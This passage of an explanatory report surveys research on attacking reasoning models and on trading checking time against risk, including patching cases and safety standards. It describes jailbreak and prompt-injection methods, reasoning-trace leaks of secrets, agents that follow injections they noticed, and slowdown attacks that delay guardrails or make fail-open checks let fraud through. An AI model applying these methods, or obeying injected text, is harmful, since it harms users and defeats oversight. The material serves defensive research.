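More reasoning did not help much when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers could reword a harmful request as a general question, which the model might be allowed to answer, and they succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules. Attackers with unlimited control over the model's internal numbers also succeeded close to 100% of the time, though ordinary users don't have that access.

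An attacker may also be able to change how long the model thinks. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made other attacks more effective, although o1-preview mostly resisted it. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning can be a bad sign too. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model was stuck in unproductive loops in those cases.

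### Results on newer models

More recent tests also find a benefit, but its size varies widely. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in an online store designed to steer them toward a worse product. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether an open OpenAI model responds safely when it must piece together a harmful request from a long text. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections and used it against GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how often each model resisted.

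| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering in a store, GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7% | – | 90.0% |
| Steering in a store, GPT-5.5 | 11.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Harmful request spread through a long text, gpt-oss | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |
| Trained attacker with one try, GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.6% | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| Trained attacker with ten tries, GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.6% | 55.0% | 56.4% |

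High effort lowered the trained attacker's success rate by only a few percentage points, much less than nine more tries raised it. The attacker was not retrained for each effort level, so one that adapted to high effort might do better.

Differences between models can matter more than effort. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. But more capable models aren't always more resistant. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

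In a small counterexample reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 with its safeguards on succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and never without it. Both rates are so low that the difference may mean little.

Reasoning also gives an attacker something to influence. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that an agent that thinks before acting makes part of its decision to follow an injection while reasoning. Agents often discussed the injection early and settled on a response later, so a model that notices an attack may still follow it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most resisted better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions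 worked on all nine. A defense based on the models' confidence failed because long reasoning made them overconfident.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated this kind of test on 12 open models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When only the final answers were judged, more reasoning helped against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the injected instructions with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest. It also kept a secret in its instructions more often, with the rate rising from about 60% to 80%. Resistance to openly harmful requests hardly changed.

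The result reversed when Wu and colleagues counted anything unsafe in the reasoning itself as a failure. On the prompt-injection test, the score of the model R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% as its budget grew. A longer trace has more places where something unsafe can appear. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a trace of *L* tokens does so is at least

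1 − (1 − p)^L

With a probability of 1 in 10,000 per token, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The two results are compatible, because a model can consider a malicious instruction in its reasoning and then reject it in its answer. The harm from exposed reasoning depends on the attacker's goal. A password in a visible trace has already leaked, but an injected instruction that the model only discusses may do no damage. Hiding the trace helps only partly. Wu and colleagues point out that an attack can take effect before the final answer if the model calls outside tools while it reasons, and that attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning with carefully worded prompts.

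### Why reasoning helps some models more than others

Longer reasoning did much less to protect models from pictures altered to fool image recognition. Attacks on a version of o1 succeeded 46% of the time at first and still 39% with the most reasoning tested. To explain this, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which is that extra computing helps more when the attacked input is made of parts that resemble the model's training data. A model can't reason its way to following a safety instruction if the attack has already corrupted its understanding of the picture. Extra computing should therefore help most where a model is already fairly robust.

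The experiment tested this on three related image models with different amounts of training against attacks. Each model had to describe a picture containing an insult, while an attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat it. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to ignore text in the picture. The table shows how hard it still was for the attacker to get the insult after 300 adjustments. Higher numbers mean a more resistant model.

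| Model | Average score under attack in earlier tests | Resistance without the instruction | Resistance with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 20.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction clearly helped only the most robust model. Less robust models did benefit from extra computation when the attacker could make only smaller changes to the image, as the hypothesis predicts. McDonald and colleagues also tested a reasoning model that gained little from longer reasoning at first, but gained significantly after they trained its vision component to withstand attacks. The evidence is good for images, although each result in the table averages only two runs.

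It is less clear whether the hypothesis explains attacks on text. In the store test, GPT-5.6 Sol started far more robust than GPT-5.5, but each gained 38.3 percentage points at its best setting. Sol did eliminate 79% of its failures, compared with 43% for GPT-5.5, so the answer depends on how one measures the gain. Training and reasoning can work together. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), an agent trained to resist prompt injection followed 1.05% of attacks when it reasoned and 14.33% when it had to act without reasoning.

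### Making a system think too long

A slowdown attack increases the time or computation a system needs, often without changing its answer. It can take just one normal-looking request, whereas an ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server with many requests.

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated puzzles in material that a reasoning model consults, such as a web page. The model spent most of its effort on the puzzle but still answered the user's question correctly. The number of reasoning tokens rose by factors of up to 13, 46 and 12 on three sets of questions, and by a factor of up to 17 with coding agents. At 46 times the length, an answer that normally takes 4 seconds would take about three minutes, and a user who sees only the answer would have no obvious sign of an attack.

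How hard a problem is for people poorly predicts how much it slows a model down. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a simple number puzzle, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Newer models may be more vulnerable, since some used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens under attack as earlier generations did.

A large increase doesn't necessarily cause a missed deadline. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey, consider a system that normally takes *T* seconds and has a deadline of *D* seconds. Suppose an attack makes one stage *A* times slower, and that stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time. If the stages run one after another, the system misses its deadline only if

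A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Suppose a system normally takes 2 seconds and has a 10-second deadline. If reasoning takes up 80% of the normal time, an attack must make the reasoning more than 6 times slower for the system to miss its deadline. If reasoning takes up only 5%, the attack must make it more than 81 times slower. In one attack described by Gu and colleagues, the software that tracks objects around a car became about 454 times slower, but the whole camera system became only about 28 times slower.

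### Delaying other users

Many people usually share a server, so an attacker might try to delay them all by forcing long answers. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that this barely works on a modern server. Even when the attacker sent half to three-quarters of the requests, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answers. The server admits a new request as soon as any running one finishes, so short requests don't wait for the attacker's long ones.

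This protection fails when the server runs out of memory. Each unfinished answer occupies some of the graphics processor's memory, and a server with none left must delay new requests or interrupt running ones and redo some of their work later. Wang and colleagues' attack fills the memory and then adds just enough load to keep it full. Other users waited 75 to 742 times as long for the first token as they did without the attack. At those rates, a wait of a tenth of a second would become 7.5 to 74 seconds.

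The shared resource can also be a safety check. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made guardrails, models that screen requests or answers for danger, up to 148 times slower. One malicious document could delay every agent that depended on the same guardrail.

### Slowing down a robot

An attacker may be able to slow a robot's decisions without sending anything directly to its model. Han, Wu and Chen (*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, 2026) placed readable text in road scenes to make models that interpret both images and language reason for longer. The attacker could not see or change the models' internals or instructions. In tests on 3,000 road images and three models, the strongest text made decisions up to 6.96 times slower. Printed text placed in front of a real camera made them up to 4.74 times slower.

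In the earlier braking example, a half-second delay added 10 m to the 33 m the car needed to stop. If an attack made that delay 4.74 times as long, the delay would add 47 m instead.

Han and colleagues measured delays but not collisions. Gu and colleagues report that in simulated driving, the car crashed about 95% of the time under the attack on tracking software, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. The outcome of such a delay depends on what the car does while it waits for an answer.

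### Limiting how long a system can think

The most direct defense is a hard token budget. It applies whether or not an attack is detected, so an attacker can't evade it by disguising the attack. Prompts and training that encourage short reasoning don't guarantee that it stays short under attack.

A limit on reasoning tokens can also cut off honest questions that need a lot of reasoning. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second, the deadline is 60 seconds, and 5% of honest questions need 8,000 tokens. A limit of 6,000 tokens keeps every answer within the deadline, but the model can't finish reasoning about any of those questions. Raising the limit to 8,000 lets it finish them 20 seconds late, but also lets an attacker make any other answer equally late.

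A token budget can also help an attacker who wants the model to think too little. Zaremba and colleagues found that an automated attacker sometimes discovered distractions that made the model reason for a very long time. Under a hard budget, such a distraction could use up the model's tokens before the model examined a suspicious instruction.

The limit must also cover the slow work. Gu and colleagues describe a defense for object-tracking software that limits how many objects the software compares. Together with a step that removes probable false objects, it cut the share of deadlines missed under attack from 100% to 0.7%. But in a different tracker, an earlier stage that the limit did not cover still took nearly 11 seconds. Limits on separate stages may also fail to protect the whole system. An agent that makes ten calls, each limited to 8 seconds, can obey every limit and still take 80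 seconds.

### Filters and reserved capacity

A filter is meant to block slowdown attacks before the model processes them, but a malicious puzzle may look like a legitimate hard question. In one test cited by Gu and colleagues, an attack got past a filter on the model's input 99.8% of the time and past a combined filter on input and output 98.4% of the time. Kumar and colleagues tried several defenses against their own attack, and most either failed or made the model worse at its task. A stricter filter would block more attacks but also reject more legitimate questions.

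Reserving capacity for trusted users protects them from everyone else's requests, but the remaining users may get much worse service. Gu and colleagues describe a system that answers easy questions on a local device and sends hard ones to a shared server. An attack that made easy inputs look hard could slow the server for everyone. Limits for each user did not stop an attacker with many accounts, so the defenders added a combined limit for all untrusted users. The slowest 1% of honest requests then took at least 0.085 seconds, down from 1.7 seconds. But the server refused 52.1% of honest requests from users who weren't logged in, up from 2.8%. The local device had to answer those, which lowered accuracy for honest users from 89.7% to 85.5%.

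### When a safety check runs out of time

When a check misses its deadline, the system can either allow the action unchecked (fail open) or block it (fail closed). An attacker who can delay the check can therefore cause a breach if the system fails open, or an outage if it fails closed.

Suppose a bank uses a model to check 10,000 payments a day for fraud. Ten are fraudulent, and the model would catch all of them if it had enough time. The check normally times out on a random 1% of payments. If the system fails open, meaning it approves payments whose checks time out, one fraudulent payment gets through every ten days on average. But an attacker who can slow the check on particular payments can get all ten through every day. The number of timeouts would rise only from about 100 a day to 110, so the bank might not notice. A designer who estimates the risk of failing open from how often timeouts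 occur by chance will therefore underestimate it.

If the system fails closed, slowing the check doesn't get any fraudulent payments through. But an attacker who overloads the checker until 60% of payments time out blocks about 6,000 payments a day, nearly all of them legitimate. A competitor or an extortionist might want that. Staff might also switch the check off to restore service, which would allow fraudulent payments through.

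An attacker can also exploit a physical machine's fallback. If a delivery robot's fallback is to stop, it can prevent a collision, but an attacker can use it to halt deliveries. In the black-box Simplex system, an attacker who kept delaying the check could keep an aircraft circling on its stored plan. Other attacks trigger the fallback without causing any delay. In a test that Gu and colleagues describe, short spoken phrases that sounded like safety warnings made robots stop up to 98.3% of the time.

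The bank could instead use a simpler check that always finishes in time, such as one that allows only small payments to accounts the customer has paid before. This lets some payments through and limits the loss from each one. But an attacker who can cause timeouts can force the bank to use the weaker check, so the bank has to test that check against deliberate attacks as well as ordinary errors.

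## How should the choice change with the stakes and the time left for checking?

A check is worthwhile if it is expected to prevent more loss than the delay causes. When there is time to check, a system should act at once if little is at stake, check first if more is at stake, and take the fallback if even a checked action would be too risky. Without time to check, it can only act or take the fallback.

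### Four choices

Suppose a company's AI system proposes new settings for 1,000 warehouse robots. The old settings waste $50 a minute, and there is a 2% chance that the new ones contain a fault. The company can:

- act now, by installing the new settings on every robot
- check first, which takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of faults
- act in a limited way, by trying the settings on 50 robots for 30 minutes before installing them on the rest
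- take the fallback, by discarding the proposal and keeping the old settings for ten hours while engineers write new ones

Checking first costs 30 × $50 = $1,500 in delay. It prevents a loss in 2% × 90% = 1.8% of cases, so it pays if a fault would cost more than $1,500/0.018, or about $83,000.

A check can also stop a correct action by mistake. Let *p* be the chance of an error, *d* the share of errors that the check catches, *L* the loss from an error and *C* the cost of the delay. If the check wrongly stops a share *a* of correct actions and each false alarm costs *F*, it pays when

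p·d·L > C + (1 − p)·a·F

If the check stopped 5% of good settings and each false alarm cost $10,000, the right side would rise by $490 and the break-even loss would be about $111,000.

The trial may catch more faults than the check, because the robots run under real conditions. The table assumes that the trial catches 99% of faults, that a fault during the trial does 5% of the full damage, and that there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the company can correct any fault it catches at no cost and that the engineers' own settings are safe.

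| Loss if all robots get faulty settings | Act now | Check first | Try on 50 robots | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $200 | $1,520 | $1,437 | $30,000 |
| $1 million | $20,000 | $3,500 | $2,615 | $30,000 |
| $100 million | $2 million | $201,500 | $120,425 | $30,000 |

The best choice also depends on whether there is time for the check or the trial:

| Situation | Act now | Check or try first | Fallback |
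|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 minutes left | Loss below $1.5 million | Not possible | Loss above $1.5 million |
| Enough time, but no way to limit the action | Below $83,000 | Check between $83,000 and $14.3 million | Above $14.3 million |
| Enough time for a trial | Below $76,000 | Try between $76,000 and $24 million | Above $24 million |

When time is short, the company should accept some risks it would otherwise check and give up some actions that a check would have made acceptable.

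A trial that catches the same share of faults as the check has no advantage of its own. If both caught 90% of faults, the trial's expected cost would be exactly 5% of the cost of acting now plus 95% of the cost of checking first, so it could not be lower than both. The trial becomes the better choice if real use reveals faults that the check misses, or if the company can run it where a fault would do little harm.

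Higher stakes can also justify a second check. If that check takes another 30 minutes and catches 90% of the faults that the first one missed, it is worth running only if the loss is above about $833,000. Each further check of this kind is justified only if the stakes are ten times as high, so checking time grows slowly with the stakes, as in the stopping-time formula. A further check is worth much less if it tends to miss the same faults as the earlier ones.

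### Irreversible, repeated and unknown errors

The rule compares average costs, which can mislead when a single loss would be impossible to recover from. Suppose each of a company's decisions earns $100,000 on average but has a 1% chance of bankrupting it. Each decision may look worthwhile, but over 100 of them the company has a 63% chance of going bankrupt. A designer should therefore limit the total chance of such a loss over the system's lifetime instead of comparing averages one decision at a time.

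An irreversible action also removes the chance to use information that arrives later. Making the action reversible can be cheaper than checking it. For example, an AI agent that deletes old customer records can't restore them if a court asks for them next month. If there is a 1% chance that someone will need the records and losing them would cost $50,000, deleting them has an expected cost of $500. Moving them to an archive for a few months might cost $20 and would let the company correct most mistakes.

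The rule can also undervalue a check if many copies of a system share the same error. Suppose 10,000 machines each have a 2% chance of making a mistake that costs $1,000. If the mistakes are independent, about 200 machines fail and the company loses about $200,000. If they all come from one shared file, there is a 2% chance that every machine fails and the company loses $10 million. The average loss is the same, but checking the file once would prevent an expected $180,000 in losses, while checking one machine's independent decision would prevent only $18. If every machine fails, the loss may also exceed $10 million, because no working machines are left to take over.

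Often nobody knows the error rate. For a loss of $1 million, the half-hour check is worth its cost if the chance of an error is above about 0.17%, so the company needs to know only whether the rate exceeds that threshold. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, it would need about 1,800 past decisions without an error, and the next decision would have to resemble them.

### Testing a security patch

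A patch is a software update that fixes a flaw, and an administrator has to decide whether to test it before installing it. An untested patch could break the company's systems, but attackers can use the flaw while the test runs.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the patch causes an outage costing $2 million, and testing would catch 90% of such problems. Testing then prevents an expected loss of

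1% × 90% × $2 million = $18,000

If attackers have a 0.1% chance per hour of causing a $5 million breach, each hour of waiting costs $5,000. Testing therefore pays only if it takes less than 18,000/5,000 = 3.6 hours. The limit is very sensitive to the chance of a breach:

| Chance of a breach per hour | Cost of waiting per hour | Longest test worth running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $50 | 15 days |
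| 0.1% | $5,000 | 3.6 hours |
| 2% | $100,000 | 11 minutes |

Being able to undo the patch quickly also lowers the limit on testing time. If the company could restore the old version fast enough to keep the cost of the outage down to $200,000, testing would prevent an expected loss of only $1,800 and be worth at most 22 minutes. The company can't undo a breach in the same way, because it can't take back stolen data.

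### Releasing the patch in stages

In a staged release, the company installs the patch on a small group of machines and watches them before continuing with the rest. Suppose it starts with a random 10% of its servers, watching them catches 90% of problems, and costs and risks are spread evenly across the servers. The longest worthwhile wait is still 3.6 hours, because a staged release is again an average of patching immediately and testing first.

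The result depends on which servers the company patches first. Suppose the 10% of servers that face the internet carry 80% of the breach risk. If the company patches those first and watches them for six hours, any outage is limited to 10% of the full loss unless the company misses the problem.

| Plan | Expected outage cost | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch everything now | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
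| Test for six hours, then patch | $2,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| Patch a random 10%, wait six hours, patch the rest | $3,800 | $27,000 | $30,800 |
| Patch the exposed 10%, wait six hours, patch the rest | $3,800 | $6,000 | $9,800 |

If the company patched the exposed servers first, it could wait up to 16 hours before the plan became worse than patching everything immediately. But those servers may also be the ones that customers use. If they accounted for half of the outage cost, the total would rise to $17,000 and the limit would fall to nine hours.

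The first group also has to be large enough to reveal the problem. If a faulty patch crashes one machine in 1,000, a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of showing at least one crash, while a group of 100 has a 10% chance. A six-hour wait would miss a fault that appears after a week of use, however large the group.

### How quickly companies patch

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) examines more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Software flaws were the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31%. Stolen or abused passwords had led the year before but fell to 13%. Companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the previous year. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

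At the example's rate of 0.1% per hour, 43 days of exposure would mean a 64% chance of a breach, so that rate fits a flaw under active attack on an exposed system better than a typical flaw on the list. Testing may also add little to the total delay. A 3.6-hour test is about 0.3% of 43 days, so a company that skipped it but changed nothing else would hardly be safer.

Verizon blames the slower fixes on a growing number of flaws. The typical organization had 50% more of these critical flaws to patch than the year before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, in which each affected machine with a listed flaw counts as one case. The number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and 35% were still open after 28 days, compared with 27% in 2024.

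Abbasi reports a median of nine days from detection to closure. This is probably shorter than Verizon's 43 days because a company can fix most of its machines quickly and still take weeks to reach the last few. He concludes that faster manual work can't close the gap and recommends automated fixing. Qualys sells such products, and his figures show that people are overloaded but not that automated fixes would break fewer systems. runZero, another security company, quotes a more cautious passage from Verizon's full report, which says that organizations at their best fix 30% to 40% of cases in the first week, so they should concentrate on choosing the right ones.

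There is less evidence about how quickly attackers now move. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI is speeding up attacks "from months to hours", but the key findings in its summary include no measurement of this. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data end before the recent surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws. AI may well have shortened the time available since then, but these figures can't show by how much.

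### India's 12-hour target

In May 2026, India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In (2026), published target times for dealing with flaws, in guidance on AI-assisted attacks:

| Type of flaw | Target |
|---|---|
| Known to be exploited, on internet-facing and most valuable systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
| Critical and reachable from outside | 1 day |
| Known to be exploited, on internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented protections are in place |
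| Critical, on high-value internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |
| No patch available | Temporary protection until there is one |

The 12-hour target is 86 times shorter than Verizon's median, but CERT-In calls the times "indicative". A company can also meet the target by reducing the risk or disconnecting the system instead of installing the patch. In the earlier example, 12 hours leaves enough time for a 3.6-hour test if the company starts at once.

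The targets get shorter as the danger from attackers grows, which matches the rule, but they don't vary with the harm a bad patch could do. A hospital and a small online shop might face the same chance of a breach, but an outage could be far worse for the hospital. The hospital would therefore have a stronger reason to disconnect the system or limit access to it while testing the patch.

### A flaw with almost no time to test

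In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites, had to fix two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. The flaws let an attacker take over a server with one request, without logging in. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), they had existed for decades, and researchers at the security company Wiz said advanced AI models had made it much easier to turn them into a working attack. Researchers from Wiz, Calif and OpenAI had reported the flaws privately so that PHP could prepare a fix.

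The details leaked on October 20, two days before the planned announcement. PHP brought its release forward by a day, to October 21. *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide from the security company Pentest-Tools.com, cites a report of attackers scanning for the flaws 5.5 hours before the fix. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) says Amazon's cloud division recorded an attempted attack on decoy servers even earlier, on October 17.

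Sources disagree about how dangerous those first days were. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that a working attack program was online before the fix. The Czech report *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*, from Root.cz, says that the programs then in circulation did not work and that researchers confirmed a successful attack only later. An administrator on October 20 could not have known which report was right, and so had no reliable hourly rate to put into the rule.

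An administrator could still work out what hourly chance of a breach would justify taking a website offline. Suppose the site earns $2,000 an hour and a breach would cost $5 million. Taking it offline pays if the chance of a breach is above 0.04% per hour. With details public and attackers already scanning, many administrators could reasonably have assumed a higher figure. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to consider taking a system offline if they couldn't fix it immediately.

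Many servers had no ordinary patch to install. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* cites a scan that found about 884,000 internet-facing machines running PHP 8.1 or older, which PHP's developers no longer support. They published limited fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1 but nothing for earlier ones. Owners of servers running versions before 7.4 had to upgrade, get help from another supplier or disconnect the machines.

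### A fast release that caused the damage

The opposite mistake is to release an update too quickly. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected devices, including computers at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through:

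1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule to its software. The definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first rules accepted any value for input 21, so the program never tried to read it.
3. On July 19, a new rule required a particular value for input 21. The automatic validator passed it because the validator also expected 21 inputs.
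4. Customers' computers tried to read the missing input, reached beyond the end of the list in memory and crashed.

CrowdStrike released program code and detection rules differently. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new code went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules took a faster route so that the company could respond quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike sent out the faulty rule because that type of rule had passed a stress test in March, earlier rules had worked, and the company trusted its validator.

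Only four such rules had gone out before, and they were not a fair sample because none of them used input 21. Even in a fair sample, four successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence.

A staged release would probably have prevented most of the damage. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, not to block an attack already under way, so a delay would have done little harm and the patching rule favored waiting.

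CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. By July 29, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online again. A designer who calls an action reversible should therefore measure how long it takes to restore everything rather than to withdraw the instruction.

CrowdStrike now releases these rules in stages, leaving time to watch each group before moving to the next, and lets customers decide when they receive the updates. It also corrected the input count and made the program check that an input exists before reading it.

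### Patches written by AI

AI systems can now write many patches themselves, which removes one source of delay. In August 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems had to find and fix flaws planted in widely used software. DARPA reported that the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those, averaging about 45 minutes per task. Systems available in late 2026 are probably better.

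Fast patch-writing helps most when no patch exists, as was the case for PHP on October 20. It does much less to shorten Verizon's 43 days when a company has a patch but hasn't installed it. The contest is also weak evidence of how often a quickly written patch would break a working business. DARPA's organizers could test each patch against flaws they had planted, whereas a company may rely on tests that miss side effects.

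If an AI system can produce a patch in 45 minutes, a 3.6-hour test takes up more than four-fifths of the total time needed to produce and test it. Companies will be under more pressure to shorten the test, although the expected loss from a bad patch hasn't changed. They could instead prepare the tests beforehand and run them in parallel, or release the patch in stages.

### Evidence that grows with the harm

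Before anyone sets a schedule, safety engineers often decide how much evidence they need. Aircraft makers follow the DO-178C standard, which assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect of its failure. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those must be confirmed by someone other than the developer.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independent confirmation | Code that the tests must cover |
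|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Levels A and B have nearly the same number of objectives, so the main additions at the top are independence and more thorough tests.

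Engineers can't show by testing alone that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years with one aircraft. Under DO-178C, the guidance used to certify aircraft software, developers therefore provide evidence of how they wrote and checked the software. This evidence is useful but indirect, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from the fact that developers met all 71 of the objectives for the most critical software.

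The industrial control standard IEC 61508 has a similar system, but it does use failure rates. It sets four safety integrity levels for equipment such as an emergency valve. At level 1, the valve may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and at level 4, less than one time in 10,000. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the owner wants at most one explosion in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in 2,000 uses, which requires level 3. If the tank stood next to a school and the owner wanted at most one explosion in 200,000 years, the valve would need level 4.

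These standards handle high stakes better than the cost rule does, because engineers don't need to estimate the harm from a delay for every decision. They are harder to apply to neural networks, because a single input can run every statement in a network's program. Such a test reveals little about the network's behavior, which depends on millions of learned numbers and not on separate branches of code. Engineers can work around this by giving the network a low level and putting a simple, fully tested monitor with a high level in charge of it, as in runtime assurance.

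### Deadlines set by rivals

A safety standard allows more time to gather evidence when the possible harm is greater, but competition can take that time away. Suppose two companies are developing the same AI product for a market worth $100 million. If both release it at the same time, each earns $50 million. If one skips its safety checks, it releases first and earns $80 million, leaving $20 million for the other. Skipping the checks costs a company an expected $20 million in later failures. The table shows what one company earns, in millions of dollars.

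| | Rival checks | Rival skips the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | 50 | 20 |
| Company skips the checks | 60 | 30 |

The company earns $10 million more by skipping the check, whatever the rival does. If both reason this way, each earns $30 million instead of $50 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Checking is better only if skipping would cost the company more than $30 million.

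The gap between private and public interests can be even larger when some of the harm falls on other people. If each unchecked product also did $40 million of expected damage to the public, the companies would still skip the checks. A law that made them pay for just over a quarter of that damage would raise the cost of skipping above $30 million, so they would check. A rule requiring both companies to check would also work. Aviation standards work this way, because regulators apply them to all competing manufacturers and none can gain time by ignoring them.

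The example assumes that the companies are equally close to release. If the rival were six months behind, a one-month check would not lose the company its lead. A company that doesn't know this may still rush, so reliable information about rivals can let it take time to check. Wartime commanders face a harder version of this problem, because an opponent has strong reasons to hide how quickly it can act and no regulator can make both sides wait.

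### Ways to buy time

Temporary protection can make a longer check worthwhile. In the patching example, a measure that blocked 80% of attacks would cut the cost of waiting from $5,000 an hour to $1,000, and extend the longest worthwhile test from 3.6 hours to 18.

PHP's developers suggested several such measures to administrators who couldn't update immediately. Hacktron lists settings that reduce the risk without removing it. Turning off progress reports for file uploads closes one known route of attack and affects few users. Restarting each PHP process after every request is safer but slows the site down. Removing PHP's memory limit makes one of the flaws harder to trigger, but a runaway request could use up all the server's memory.

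An outside service can provide some protection until a company installs the patch. The internet company Cloudflare filtered known attacks before they reached its customers' sites, including those on free plans. According to IBTimes UK, attackers soon began changing their requests to get past the filters. A company should therefore expect such a filter to become less effective over time and still install the patch as soon as it can.

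Keeping a flaw secret also gives people more time to prepare. PHP's developers gave the fixes to Linux distributors early so that updates for many servers would be ready on the day of the public release. The leak left less time for this. Plans that depend on secrecy need a fallback in case it fails.

A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when losses or activity pass a limit. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. If it falls 20%, they close until the next day. The pauses give people time to find out what is happening. Critics argue that traders may rush to sell as prices approach a limit, which would make the fall worse.

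A breaker can also enforce a limit on an AI agent's total refunds, like the daily limit for the shop. If the agent can issue 100 refunds a minute of up to $50 each, a limit of $20,000 an hour would stop it after four minutes at the maximum rate. Without the breaker, a fault could cost $150,000 during a half-hour review. The limit should be well above normal activity, or staff will get used to overriding it.

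The breaker must also stay open long enough for a review. If a review takes 30 minutes and the agent restarts automatically after 15, the agent will resume issuing refunds before anyone knows what went wrong.
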